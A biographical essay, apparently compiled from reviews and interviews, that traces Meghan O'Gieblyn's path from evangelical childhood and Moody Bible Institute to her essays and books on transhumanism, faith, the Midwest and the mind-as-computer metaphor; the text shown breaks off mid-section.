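# Meghan O'Gieblyn: from Moody Bible Institute to essayist on technology and faith

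## Evangelical upbringing, Moody Bible Institute and loss of faith

Meghan O'Gieblyn is an American essayist who writes about Christianity, the Midwest and the ideas behind new technology. She grew up in an evangelical family (evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the faith), studied theology at Moody Bible Institute in Chicago, and then left both the school and the religion. Her training helps her recognise old theological questions in technology debates that most participants consider secular and new. In *Finding Meaning*, a 2021 Publishers Weekly interview, she said she had noticed religious ideas reappearing in conversations about technology, while critics of the industry seemed to have forgotten the older arguments about body, mind and free will.

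### Childhood and the fear of hell

O'Gieblyn's family moved between Illinois, Michigan and Wisconsin, according to a review in The Point of her first book, *Interior States* (2018). In south-east Michigan they belonged to a dwindling Baptist congregation. In her Guardian article *How do you sell God in the 21st century*, O'Gieblyn recalled a pastor who preached that hell was a real place where sinners suffer for eternity. In Sunday school she memorised a verse in which the devil prowls like a lion looking for someone to devour. Her parents blamed chronic sins such as alcoholism or adultery on "spiritual warfare". She was homeschooled, and she wrote that she was too young and sheltered to see this worldview as anachronistic. The family also stockpiled provisions for an apocalypse they expected in 2000, according to Jonathan Malesic's review of the book in the Catholic magazine America.

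O'Gieblyn was considered "saved" from the age of five, according to The Millions' *Meghan O’Gieblyn Wryly Guides Us through the ‘Interior States’* (2018). In churches like hers, a person becomes saved by sincerely saying the "sinner's prayer", which asks Jesus to enter the heart. As a child, she reasoned that if one sentence could let Jesus in, another could send him away, and once she had thought of that second sentence she could not stop thinking it. As The Point's reviewer retells the story from her essay "Hell", she would immediately repeat the proper prayer, worried that a car accident or an aneurysm might kill her in the seconds between, while she was technically unsaved.

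In Ploughshares' *I’ve always been wary of easy answers*, an interview with Emily Webber, O'Gieblyn described a film her church youth group showed about teenagers who die in a car crash and wait in line for judgement amid dry-ice fog. Those who turn out not to be saved go down to hell in elevators. She thought the film was horrible, "like a bad driver's ed. video", and it had terrified her.

### Moody Bible Institute

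Moody is an evangelical college in Chicago named after its founder, the nineteenth-century evangelist Dwight L. Moody. Its nickname is the "West Point of Christian Service". O'Gieblyn entered at 18 and studied theology for two years. The attacks of September 11, 2001 happened during her second year, so she probably arrived in the autumn of 2000. She planned to become a missionary after graduating.

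According to an essay on her first two books in The Point, students at Moody could not dance or watch movies, and they argued about predestination over soft-serve ice cream in the student centre. They read the Bible literally and did not study liberal theologians. O'Gieblyn has nonetheless defended Moody as intellectually serious. In a Vox interview that Subjective News Reader's *11 October 2018* (2018) reposted, she said students learned intricate methods for proving that God made the earth in six days, and that within its own closed world this worked as "a system of rational thought". She has also argued that literalism is harder than liberal theology, because a literalist has to fit wildly inconsistent passages of scripture into one story of redemption, while a liberal reader can let them disagree.

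On Friday nights the students practised street evangelism. O'Gieblyn and her friends, at times standing outside a Banana Republic clothing shop, drew the plan of salvation on a portable chalkboard, handed out tracts and invited passers-by to get saved. According to Malesic's review in America, they had few takers. On campus everyone used "sin", "repentance" and "hell" without noticing them, but in front of lit shop windows, O'Gieblyn wrote, the words "sounded ancient and fierce".

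### Dispensationalism

She later compared technological forecasting with the eschatology she learned in this education, the branch of theology concerned with the end of history, resurrection and final judgement. In *God in the Machine*, a Guardian essay, O'Gieblyn (2017) described a theology that divides all of history into successive stages, in each of which God reveals more of his truth. Theologians call the scheme dispensationalism and the stages dispensations.

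The best-known version, which the American minister Cyrus Scofield popularised in his annotated Bible of 1909, has seven dispensations. In each one God sets people a test, they fail it, and the stage ends in a judgement. Innocence lasts from the creation to the expulsion from Eden. Conscience ends in Noah's flood, and Human Government ends at the tower of Babel. Promise begins with Abraham, and Law begins when Moses receives the commandments. The death of Christ opens the sixth, Grace, in which God offers salvation through faith. The seventh is the Kingdom, Christ's thousand-year reign on earth. Most dispensationalists believe that before this reign Christ will lift believers, living and dead, into the sky, an event called the Rapture, and that a period of catastrophe will follow for everyone else.

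O'Gieblyn's teachers told her that she was living in the Dispensation of Grace, the second-to-last stage of history. A student who believed this knew roughly her place in history and its direction, and had some reason to think she might never die. The pastors of her childhood kept proposing new dates for the Rapture. In the 2017 essay, she wrote that when she stopped believing, she mourned the loss of this story more than the death of God, and that even her sense of time was no longer coherent.

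### The doubts

At Moody, O'Gieblyn's trouble with hell differed from her childhood trouble with it. The sinner's prayer had made salvation depend on her own decision, but several of her teachers held a revived form of Calvinism, in which God decides before anyone's birth who will be saved. In WNYC Studios' *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, a radio interview with Brooke Gladstone, she explained that under this doctrine, the people God passes over cannot accept the gospel, yet they suffer in hell for eternity for not accepting it. Many Christians would reply that the damned choose their fate freely, but a strict believer in predestination cannot give that reply, at least in its simple form.

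Her professors gave a different answer. They said that the doctrine might look unethical to her, but that God's ways are higher than ours. The Book of Job contains the same answer. When Job asks why he has to suffer, God speaks from a whirlwind about how little a human mind can grasp. O'Gieblyn found this the most frustrating part of Bible school. The reply protects the doctrine from any moral objection, which also means it gives a doubter no reason to think the doctrine just.

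In her second year, O'Gieblyn read *The Brothers Karamazov* and considered for the first time how a benevolent God could have created a world with evil in it. She sided with Ivan Karamazov, who holds that no final harmony can cancel the suffering that came before it. This objection is broader than the one about predestination, because it would stand even if God saved everyone, and it counts against the happy ending on which dispensationalism depends. Friends in her dormitory prayer group assured her that all Christians struggled with such questions. She nodded, then pictured herself as a missionary in a remote country, crumbling when a listener pointed out contradictions she could not explain.

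She wrote about this period in "Hell", which appeared in The Point's *Issue 9* (2015). She told Ploughshares that the essay began when she suddenly remembered the elevator film, and that within a couple of weeks it had grown to 10,000 words on the theology of hell, being at Bible school during September 11 and the shrinking vocabulary for evil in American culture. The Dish's *Different Ways Of Being Damned* (2014) quoted a passage in which she pointed out that the Bible has several words for hell, among them sheol, Gehenna, hades and tartarus, which later theology and the King James translators merged into one. Depictions of hell also changed with the times. Torture was added in the second century, when Roman crowds watched Christians being tortured in public, and Dante gave lower hell the walls and moats of a feudal city. This history makes the fixed, literal hell of her childhood sermons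 look like a composite, though it does not show that hell does not exist.

O'Gieblyn regretted that many churches had stopped talking about hell, some of them after market research. In a line that The Millions quoted, she faulted Protestant churches for going quiet about evil because they worried about looking out of date. The Guardian article opens with a branding consultant's joke relaunch of hell, with no demons and the slogan "Simply Heavenly". She had left the faith over damnation, which she rejected as an account of what a just God would do, but she valued the language of hell because it let ordinary people admit that evil was in them too.

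It is less certain how much hell contributed to her loss of faith. In his introduction to their conversation in *Rejecting Enlightenment* (O'Gieblyn and Palattella, 2026), John Palattella wrote that "Hell" traces the loss to her dissatisfaction with the answers on offer about damnation. Malesic complained in the magazine *America* that she never explains in *Interior States* how the loss happened, though he noted her disappointment with the evangelical response to September 11. O'Gieblyn called it a "glacial severance", and she left the church only after some time abroad. She told the interviewer Nathan Goldman that she had once tried to link her essays into a memoir but gave up, partly because she dreaded telling the definitive story of how she left Christianity. Hell and the problem of evil are the causes she has documented best, and she has avoided ranking them.

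Losing her faith affected O'Gieblyn for years. She told Goldman that, in her experience, it amounted to finding out that life has no meaning, though people sometimes treat it like a child's discovery about Santa Claus. She could think of little except how absurd it was that nobody knew why humans were on earth.

### Reading Kurzweil

O'Gieblyn was living alone in Chicago and working nights as a cocktail waitress, during a period of addiction that she writes about in her 2026 memoir. A bartender at the jazz club lent her *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Her 2017 essay dates this to 2006, a few years after she left Moody, but *All the Eternal Questions*, a review of her second book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, puts it at around 2009. Her own date is the better one, and it agrees with her remark to Ploughshares that she had the obsession in her early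 twenties. She would have been about 24 in 2006 and 27 in 2009.

Kurzweil is a leading advocate of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, divides evolution into epochs. As O'Gieblyn describes his scheme, humanity had reached the fifth, in which human intelligence begins to merge with machines. Next would come the Singularity, when machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and people merge with it, which the book dates to 2045. Kurzweil argued from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. That rate multiplies power by roughly a thousand in twenty years and a million in forty, so a forecast for a few decades ahead that sounds absurd today can seem to follow from arithmetic. In *An Interview with Wired’s Spiritual Advisor Meghan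 O’Gieblyn* (Wenger), she said this argument had made the prophecies seem scientific to her, but that Moore's law only sounds like a law of physics and people had come to dispute it.

The promise that mattered most to her was mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Kurzweil thinks of consciousness as a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time. In his view, the body is the hardware that currently runs the pattern, and other hardware could in principle run it after the body fails. But a copy of the pattern might be a different person, or might not be conscious at all. O'Gieblyn later told Wenger that the copy might talk and act exactly like the original without experiencing anything, and that the original would be dead.

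In 2006 she was not receptive to that objection. Losing her faith had left her believing that her body was only matter, like the plastic seat of the train she rode home on. A pattern that could outlive the body seemed close enough to a soul. The epochs gave history a direction again and, as at Moody, placed her near the end of it. Transhumanism also avoided the problem that had driven her out of the church, which was why an all-powerful and benevolent God would allow so much suffering. In the transhumanist account, human beings bring about their own redemption, slowly and with many mistakes. She carried the book everywhere in her backpack, like "a secret gospel", and was afraid of being seen with it.

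Within months she was spending her afternoons at the public library reading about nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. She moved on to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the world may be a computer simulation, and wondered whether she could pray to whoever was running it. She then got out her old study Bible to search the prophecies for signs of the coming technology. Her accounts differ on when she saw the resemblance between transhumanism and Christianity. On the radio she said that it struck her years later, and that the atheism of most transhumanists had kept her from seeing it. In the 2017 essay, she was already asking at the height of her obsession whether transhumanist ideas might be the events that the Bible describes. She may mean that she sensed the resemblance at the time but didn't understand it until later. "Ghost in the Cloud", the longer n+1 version of that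 essay, developed the resemblance into a historical argument.

She had started writing fiction around the time she left Moody, while reading Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, who led her to believe that a novel was the place to argue about God and the purpose of life. Wisconsin Book Festival's *Meghan O'Gieblyn* lists, without dates, a BA in English from Loyola University Chicago and a Master of Fine Arts in fiction from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In Madison she found everyone writing psychological realism, which had no room for such arguments. She disguised hers as themes, which she told Goldman made her stories muddled. Around 2011 she began writing essays and was relieved to say directly what she meant.

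## Magazine essays and Interior States, to 2019

### First essays

O'Gieblyn first published in small magazines. She told Goldman that the Los Angeles Review of Books, Boston Review, Guernica and especially The Point, a Chicago magazine of philosophy and criticism, had let her attempt work that was ambitious for a beginner. Three essays in her first book first appeared in The Point. The Threepenny Review published "Dispatch from Flyover Country" in 2016. In spring 2017 n+1 published "Ghost in the Cloud", and The Guardian ran a shorter version.

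O'Gieblyn's essays usually began with an opinion everyone around her shared. Most of her friends in Madison were atheists or agnostics who talked about fundamentalists as if they were all alike. Having left the church herself, she agreed with many of their complaints but thought their premises left too much out. She began writing about the Midwest after friends came back from New York and California for the holidays and all called the region boring and provincial, as though "reading the same script".

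Reviewers often place essays like hers in the confessional tradition, but O'Gieblyn prefers the evangelical term "testimony". Her church had no ritual of confession. Instead, believers stood before the congregation and told how God's grace had changed their lives, and the story itself was the evidence that they were saved. She similarly uses her own life as evidence for an argument, alongside reporting and criticism. "Ghost in the Cloud" draws on a documentary film, the history of Christian doctrine, an interview with a pastor and her own bad years in Chicago. One person's life can show that something happens but not how common it is, which limits what the essay can prove about transhumanists in general.

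### "Ghost in the Cloud"

O'Gieblyn opens with a scene from 2009. Ray Kurzweil, whose book she had carried around in her twenties, stands in a Massachusetts storage unit among boxes of his father's photographs, letters and financial papers. His father died in 1970, and Kurzweil believes that artificial intelligence will one day use this material, with DNA samples, to bring him back. Kurzweil has to live until the Singularity to see it happen. O'Gieblyn then quotes the Apostle Paul: "We will not all sleep, but we shall all be changed."

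O'Gieblyn argues that transhumanist theories of the future are "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", though few transhumanists would admit it. David Peterson quotes the passage at length in *Transhumanism* (2017), a response on the Christian site Mockingbird.

Like dispensationalism, Kurzweil's scheme divides history into stages. Cabinet (2017) lists his six epochs as physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the Singularity, and finally the spread of intelligence through the universe until the universe "wakes up". O'Gieblyn places the present in the fifth epoch, one stage from the end, as her teachers at Moody did in the dispensational scheme. Cabinet's list would put it in the fourth, just before the Singularity. Dispensations end in judgement, whereas each of Kurzweil's epochs builds on the success of the last, and his scheme has no hell.

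O'Gieblyn points out that the New Testament describes resurrection as a single event at the end of history, when the dead rise and the living receive immortal flesh. Many people think instead that a Christian's soul goes to heaven at death. The parallel with transhumanism depends on the New Testament meaning, because the Singularity also comes once, and those who survive until then need never die. Transhumanism has more trouble with people who are already dead. A program that rebuilt Kurzweil's father from letters and DNA would have no brain to scan, so the worry that an uploaded mind is only a copy applies even more strongly to him.

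Christians and transhumanists have also had the same argument about the body. Uploading a mind to a computer sounds like an escape from the flesh, and critics accuse its supporters of dualism, the belief that mind and body are separate. Some supporters answer that an uploaded life would be physical too. O'Gieblyn quotes Eric Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University, who writes that uploading "aims at the intensification of the flesh". Early church fathers likewise insisted on a bodily resurrection, against Christians who wanted only the soul saved. She finds it ironic that transhumanists discuss these questions as if they were the first to ask them.

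Both stories end in redemption. Goldman quotes O'Gieblyn's remark in the essay that she still finds Christianity's promises beautiful, above all the idea that human existence "ultimately resolves into harmony". Kurzweil's sixth epoch offers a similar ending, although Cabinet notes that he carefully avoids its theological implications. Ivan Karamazov's objection, which O'Gieblyn had accepted at Moody, also applies here, because an awakened universe would not cancel the suffering that came before it.

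The n+1 subtitle, "Transhumanism's Simulation Theology", refers to Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. During slow hours at the bar, O'Gieblyn went back over Pascal, Leibniz and Augustine, replacing "God" with "programmers". This suggested an answer to the problem of evil. A perfect creator could have made a perfect world, but programmers make mistakes, so evil might be a bug. She remembered a joke by the novelist John Barth that the universe was somebody's doctoral dissertation and would earn a B minus. However, a creator who makes mistakes cannot guarantee a happy ending.

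### The historical evidence

O'Gieblyn traces the word "transhuman" to Henry Francis Cary's 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*. As Dante rises into the heavens, his body changes in a way he cannot describe: "Words may not tell of that transhuman change." O'Gieblyn reads the scene as a dramatisation of the resurrection, though in the poem the general resurrection has not yet happened. The date alone also proves little, because a later writer can use an old word without inheriting its original ideas.

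Her better evidence is a line of Christians who thought people could bring about the resurrection by material means. She begins with medieval alchemy and the friar Roger Bacon, who sought an elixir that would give the living the qualities of resurrected bodies. In the nineteenth century the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov argued that humanity should use science to raise the dead. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later expected evolution to converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. His friend Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist, took up the idea of directed evolution without the religion and called it transhumanism, which he defined as humanity's attempt to overcome its limitations and reach "fuller fruition".

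The friendship between Teilhard and Huxley matters most because it shows how the idea could have passed from a priest to a secular biologist. The link to Kurzweil relies more on resemblance, but people who fear death and want history to have a point may invent similar stories independently.

Near the end, the essay turns to reporting. O'Gieblyn tracked down Christopher Benek, chair of the board of the Christian Transhumanist Association, whom *The Daily Show* had made look foolish, and met him at a café in Fort Lauderdale. The conversation was awkward until she asked whether technology might be the way humanity achieved the resurrection, and then they talked for a long time. She left disappointed and realised she had been hoping he would show her a way back to the faith, backed by the certainty of science. She wrote that she had given up Christianity and then spent ten years trying to re-create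 its visions. In the closing scene, she watches joggers crossing a bridge at dusk. Their hope of holding off decay may be a delusion, but she asks whether it would be more virtuous to accept that people are only dust.

### Ancestry and truth

O'Gieblyn claims that transhumanist ideas descend from Christianity, that most transhumanists don't know this, and that her own attraction to them was a religious longing. She doesn't use this ancestry to argue that the Singularity won't happen. A forecast with religious origins can still be true, just as chemistry is true although it grew partly out of alchemy. Whether a computer could ever hold a human mind depends on evidence about computing and consciousness. In later interviews she made separate arguments on those points, objecting to Moore's law and to the idea that a copy would be the same person.

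The forecast's religious ancestry gives those who accept it some reason for caution. Kurzweil's book gave O'Gieblyn back nearly everything she had lost with her faith, and she felt that its arithmetic had persuaded her. Someone who badly wants a conclusion to be true should ask for better evidence than feeling convinced. But this warning best fits people who have lost their faith, since an engineer who never expected the Rapture may accept Kurzweil's forecast for quite different reasons.

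Some readers have used her story to dismiss transhumanism. Pints with Aquinas' *Transhumanism is Just a Religion for Atheists* retells it as if the religious pattern were enough to refute the movement, and wrongly states that she met Kurzweil, when she had read his book. Michael Baggot (2024), in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, agrees that transhumanism borrows heavily from Christianity, including its heresies as well as its orthodoxy. He separately objects that the pursuit of digital immortality loses sight of the unity of the human person, an objection transhumanists would have to answer on its merits.

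### The reply from Christian transhumanists

Christian transhumanists welcome the continuity between Christianity and transhumanism. Micah Redding, the director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, had O'Gieblyn on his podcast in June 2017. The notes to Redding and O'Gieblyn (2017), *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism*, describe losing faith as losing a story about history, and add that transhumanism, like Christianity, embraces "history's dramatic significance". A year earlier, Redding (2016), in *For the humans and transhumans among us*, was already asking whether transhumanism could lead people back to orthodoxy, so he did not develop this position in response to her.

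Redding explains the idea in *Transhumanism and the Christian Story* with a story about explorers. In it, Christian Europe sends out an expedition that discovers humanism, and humanism sends out its own, which discovers transhumanism. Redding thinks it is time for the explorers to return to the "mother culture" and report what they found. He sees the family connection as a reason for reunion, whereas O'Gieblyn sees an irony in it.

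Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, goes further in *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026), which answers a different critic. He writes that resurrection and immortality need not break the laws of physics and can be "natural possibilities, even practical aspirations". On this view, a technological resurrection could be how the Christian one happens, so the two would not compete.

The position is coherent for someone who already believes that God works through human effort, but the shared history doesn't support it. If a forecast's Christian ancestry cannot refute it, that ancestry cannot confirm it either. Redding also made O'Gieblyn's essay sound more hopeful than it is. In a July 2017 post in *N+1 Magazine*, Redding wrote that O'Gieblyn had realised she was on a winding path back to Christianity, but the essay leaves O'Gieblyn outside the church and doesn't suggest she expects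 to return. Not all Christians welcome the connection. Peterson admired the essay but drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. He thinks that neither human effort nor a clever interpretation can bring about the redemption that Jesus offers.

### Interior States

"Ghost in the Cloud" became part of O'Gieblyn's first book. People in publishing had told her that nobody could sell an essay collection by a new author, and she had given up on the idea until Gerry Howard, an editor at Anchor, asked whether she had considered it. Anchor published *Interior States* on 9 October 2018. It contains fifteen pieces, most of which had already appeared in magazines, according to Kirkus Reviews. Their subjects include hell, Christian rock, Mike Pence, the dubious virtue of niceness, and the way stories about motherhood borrow the form of a religious conversion.

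The essays are about either faith or the Midwest. O'Gieblyn told Goldman that she saw the connection only when she put them together. Her kind of evangelicalism had grown out of the theology of Midwestern evangelists such as Dwight Moody. She also thought that people in a region whose industries had declined felt a loss of direction similar to her own after losing her faith. The essays are not in chronological order, so she printed the year and place of publication after each one, partly to let readers see which came before the 2016 election.

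"Dispatch from Flyover Country" brings the two subjects together. O'Gieblyn and her husband had moved into a trailer in the woods near Muskegon, Michigan, up the hill from the Bible camp where she spent her childhood summers. The camp is called Maranatha, Aramaic for "Come, Lord", and its builders carved "The Lord is Coming" into the wall of the tabernacle. O'Gieblyn remarks that everyone is still waiting. Her parents own a cottage there on an eroding dune, and when she reminded her mother of the biblical fool who built his house on sand, her mother told her not to be so literal.

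The essay presents the Midwest as a place that other people pass through. Its major cities grew as hubs for goods bound elsewhere, and its residents have learned not to expect much from announcements about the future. When O'Gieblyn mentioned self-driving cars to the regulars at the Chicago bar where she worked, one of them would hold up his phone and complain that he couldn't get a signal south of Van Buren Street. She first took this for cynicism but later decided it was closer to stoicism. Friends who had made money in the Bay Area came home and described brain-computer interfaces with the fervour of pioneers, and she and her husband played the rube for fun. The essay already expresses much of the scepticism in "Ghost in the Cloud", but as a regional attitude.

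O'Gieblyn is also critical of the Midwest. In Madison she developed what she calls a physical allergy to public radio. On the drive home from teaching, she listened to a fundamentalist preacher because the rhythm of his conviction calmed her, though she no longer believed what he was saying. She found her educated friends evasive and wanted them to state what they believed before they argued about anything.

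"A Species of Origins" describes a visit to the Creation Museum in Kentucky, which presents the biblical account of creation as science. O'Gieblyn writes that creationism came to seem "deeply seductive" to her only after she had stopped believing in God. She told Goldman that people born into the faith have no reason to think about its emotional appeal, because to them it is simply the truth. After leaving the faith, she could see how comforting it had been to think that history had an author. The essay therefore explains, as a refutation would not, why intelligent people might want creationism to be true.

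In "Contemporaries" she has dinner with friends at an overpriced restaurant, where they discuss their personal growth. She enjoys the conversation and notices how close it comes to confession. The reviewer in The Point quotes a later passage in which she wakes at night in a panic, sure that she has forgotten "the original question".

### Reception and prizes

Most reviewers liked the book. Nick Ripatrazone called it "often stunning, always measured" in The Millions, and Goldman called O'Gieblyn "an essayist of uncommon vision". In *Referential Mania*, a 2018 review for Curator, Hal Koss wrote that she excuses nobody, including herself. Josef Kuhn, in *Straddling the Divide*, found an "aching awareness of absence" throughout the collection.

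The clearest reservation about *Interior States* came from Publishers Weekly, which praised every essay as well crafted but said the collection "feels scattered". O'Gieblyn partly conceded this when she told Goldman that the book's unity came from her obsessions and not from a plan. In *America*, Jonathan Malesic complained that she never explains how she lost her faith, but she left that out on purpose.

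*Interior States* won the 2018 Believer Book Award for nonfiction, according to Penguin Random House and the Wisconsin Book Festival. The editors of The Believer, a literary magazine, gave the award each year to books they considered among the best written and most underappreciated. The awards first included a nonfiction category in 2018, according to The Believer's *The 2018 Believer Book Awards*.

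Her other honours went to single essays. Leslie Jamison chose "Dispatch from Flyover Country" for *The Best American Essays 2017*. A review of the anthology on OverDrive, a library e-book service, counted the essay among the lighter pieces and said it extols the Midwest, a description that misses most of the essay's unease. O'Gieblyn has also won three Pushcart Prizes, which honour work from small presses and magazines. The biography printed with Wenger's interview does not date them, so some may be later than 2019.

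O'Gieblyn was a finalist for a 2020 National Magazine Award for "Good Shepherds", an essay from the June/July 2019 issue of The Believer. The same biography wrongly dates the nomination to 2019. The American Society of Magazine Editors' *Essays and Criticism* (2020) lists the essay among the finalists, which the society announced on 6 February 2020, while *Ellies 2019 Finalists Announced* (2019) lists no nominations for The Believer. The 2020 prize went to John Lee Clark's "Tactile Art", in the magazine Poetry.

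## God, Human, Animal, Machine and the columns, 2019 to 2025

### "Objects of Despair"

From January to May 2019, O'Gieblyn wrote a monthly column for The Paris Review called "Objects of Despair". She modeled it on the work of the French critic Roland Barthes, who wrote in the 1950s about wrestling, detergent and other everyday things as modern myths. *Objects of Despair* (O'Gieblyn, 2019) discusses a vegetable burger that bleeds, mirrors, Mars, drones, and a clock that engineers were building under a Texas mountain to run for ten thousand years. After eating the burger, she noticed a pinkish-brown stain on her plate that reminded her of a wooden Madonna in Italy that supposedly weeps blood.

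Until then technology had been an occasional subject for O'Gieblyn, chiefly in "Ghost in the Cloud". Now she wrote about it nearly every month, and her column on drones contains an early version of the argument in her second book. The column describes how she spent almost an hour at her sister's home in Albania watching silent aerial footage of protests in Romania and floods in California on television. She began to feel that she was in the far future, looking back at a civilisation that had ended. She calls this a delusion, and thinks people suffer a similar one about algorithms. The height of a drone and the scale of a data set both make it tempting to believe that one has escaped the human point of view and reached "divine objectivity". But thought does not arise from information, she wrote, "any more than consciousness arises from the complexity of a computer".

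She asserts this in the column without arguing for it. She began to make the argument that summer in "Good Shepherds", her Believer essay about algorithms, and she reworked much of the essay for the book.

### Writing the book

Doubleday published *God, Human, Animal, Machine* on 24 August 2021. Its seven sections are called Image, Pattern, Network, Paradox, Metonymy, Algorithm and Virality, and they move between philosophy, physics, the history of religion and O'Gieblyn's own life.

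O'Gieblyn originally meant to leave her own life out of *God, Human, Animal, Machine*. In *Immersed in Another Consciousness*, a 2024 email interview with Mattyasovszky, she said she had wanted to write a serious book and was going through a phase of thinking memoir wasn't serious. The drafts kept growing until they felt like "an unwieldy Wikipedia article". She then realised that her difficulty was also the book's subject. She explained in The Millions' *Through the Human Lens* (2021) that science describes the world from the outside, while a person can observe consciousness only from the inside, and that several fields have got stuck between these two views. Once she put herself in the book, she knew which questions she needed to answer.

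### Metaphors taken literally

O'Gieblyn thinks people cannot do without metaphor. She cites the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who found that even ordinary talk about time depends on spatial metaphors, as when the future lies "ahead" and the past "behind". She objects to metaphors that people have forgotten are metaphors, especially the comparison between minds and computers.

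In her account, researchers adopted that comparison because they wanted to study thought scientifically, but consciousness couldn't be measured in a laboratory and seemed too much like the soul. If they described the mind as a pattern of information, they could treat thinking as computation and leave experience out. The mathematician Claude Shannon had already defined information in a way that suited them, measuring the quantity in a message and ignoring its meaning. On his measure, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whatever is at stake.

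Researchers used to put words like "think" and "understand" in quotation marks when they applied them to machines. O'Gieblyn told The Millions that the marks gradually disappeared, without anyone deciding to drop them. Meanwhile, people began to say that they were "processing" bad news or could not "retrieve" a name. She compares this to later generations of believers taking literally a passage that earlier ones read as a figure of speech. In religion, someone who refuses to admit that a metaphor is a metaphor is a fundamentalist, and she thinks the word also fits scientists who insist that the mind really is a computer.

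Taken literally, the metaphor of the mind as software and the brain as hardware brings back the soul, because it makes the mind distinct from the body again, as it was for Descartes. In an extract from the book, published in The Paris Review as *Does Technology Have a Soul?* (2021), O'Gieblyn gives the usual reply that software always has to run on something physical. She suspects that the metaphor appeals to people anyway because it lets them keep a mind that is more than matter. The philosopher Hilary Putnam was pleased that the metaphor offered "an autonomous mental life" without any ghosts.

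Theological problems then return as technical ones, as resurrection did in "Ghost in the Cloud". "All the eternal questions have become engineering problems," she writes, but she does not think that recasting them this way has solved any of them.

A defender of the computer metaphor could accept all this history and still disagree. Calling the heart a pump was once a comparison with a machine, and it turned out to be literally true. O'Gieblyn's best answer is that anyone can watch a heart pump, but no outside observation shows whether a system has experiences. She also borrows the philosopher John Searle's argument that since nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet, nobody should expect a simulation of consciousness to be conscious. But a simulated calculator really does add, so Searle's argument works only if consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic,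 which is what the two sides disagree about.

O'Gieblyn made a stronger claim to Mattyasovszky, saying that people invented the metaphor to avoid accounting for consciousness, so the idea that consciousness will "emerge" from computers makes no sense. This goes further than her evidence. The metaphor's history is a good reason not to treat a computer's skill as proof of an inner life, but it cannot show that a computer could never have one.

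She also criticizes people who defend human uniqueness. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought chess was a creative activity like music. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, he said he had learned that chess did not require thought. As computers mastered the abstract tasks once considered the height of intelligence, people started to say that feeling and perception were what really mattered. Humans share these with animals, and O'Gieblyn notes that people had for centuries denied that animals had minds, on the grounds that animals could not reason.

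### Disenchantment

The book's other main idea is disenchantment, the view that modern science emptied the world of spirits, purposes and inherent meaning. The term is associated with the German sociologist Max Weber. O'Gieblyn traces the process to Descartes, who divided reality into thinking mind and measurable matter. *I Bark, Therefore I Am*, another extract from the book, credits this division with making modern science possible, because it allowed physicists to describe nature without mentioning God or themselves.

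Scientists had set the mind aside because it was too hard to study, and in her view the trouble came later, when some thinkers concluded that it did not exist. Her main example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that the brain is nothing but computation and that the feeling of an inner self watching it all is an illusion. Dennett's defenders would say he rejected a mistaken picture of experience rather than experience itself. O'Gieblyn finds the theory absurd but does not fully trust her reaction. If most of her thinking is unconscious, she may be rejecting the theory only because it hurts her pride.

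O'Gieblyn recalls that students at Moody argued for hours because they believed a person's eternal fate depended on her beliefs. In Madison, her friends rarely try to persuade each other of anything and talk endlessly about diets and exercise. She told The Millions that when she feels depressed, she thinks about how much she slept, and that if she lashes out at someone, she probably needs a sandwich. She now finds it hard to believe that her thoughts have much effect on anything.

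Like many people, O'Gieblyn is drawn to the idea of reversing disenchantment. She takes seriously panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of everything that exists, partly because it would remove the gap between the inner life and the outer world. But in a passage that The Marginalian's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* quotes, she asks what it can mean to long for "connection" when social media companies have taken over the word. She is less patient with the theory that this universe is one of many. She finds it "guilty of the very hubris" that its supporters say it cures, since it too claims a view from outside the human position.

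O'Gieblyn draws on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg to explain why these problems keep coming back. Blumenberg thought that many modern projects try to answer questions left over from medieval Christianity, which people no longer recognise because the original setting has gone. O'Gieblyn adds that people who do not know this history tend to repeat answers that failed the first time.

### The robot dog

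The book opens with Aibo, a robot dog made by Sony, which O'Gieblyn had on loan. She taught it to roll over, shake and dance. Her husband called it creepy and asked whether the red light in its nose was a camera, but within days he was using its name and telling it off for refusing to go to bed. One afternoon she found it peering into the gap beside the refrigerator, and her husband said his old dog, Oscar, used to do that too.

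Both of them knew how the machine worked, but knowing made little difference. O'Gieblyn thinks people attribute life to objects almost automatically, so feeling that something is alive is poor evidence that it is. She contrasts a friend who sneered at robot companions with the Buddhist priest in Japan who held funerals for broken Aibos and told a newspaper that everything has a bit of soul. She then reasons that if she can imagine a mind in a plastic dog, she may have imagined her own. A familiar objection is that somebody has to be doing the imagining.

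The experiment ended because of privacy concerns. While she was out, the dog had roamed the apartment, scanning the furniture and bookcases, and her husband claimed it took special interest in the Marxist criticism. Under the contract, its data went to the cloud. She argued that for most of history people had accepted that gods and spirits were watching them and had probably been happier. She knew she was being unreasonable, and put the dog back in its box that afternoon.

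### The hidden God and the black box

O'Gieblyn's most developed comparison is between learning algorithms and a God whose reasons believers cannot know. The God of her childhood resembled the God of Thomas Aquinas, who made an orderly world that human reason could understand, and she had assumed that her conscience reflected the same order. At Moody she read theologians who held that an act is right only because God commands it. She calls this nominalism, after the late medieval school that developed it, though philosophers usually call this part of the doctrine voluntarism. Calvin and Luther adopted it, and her professors used the same reasoning to answer her doubts about hell.

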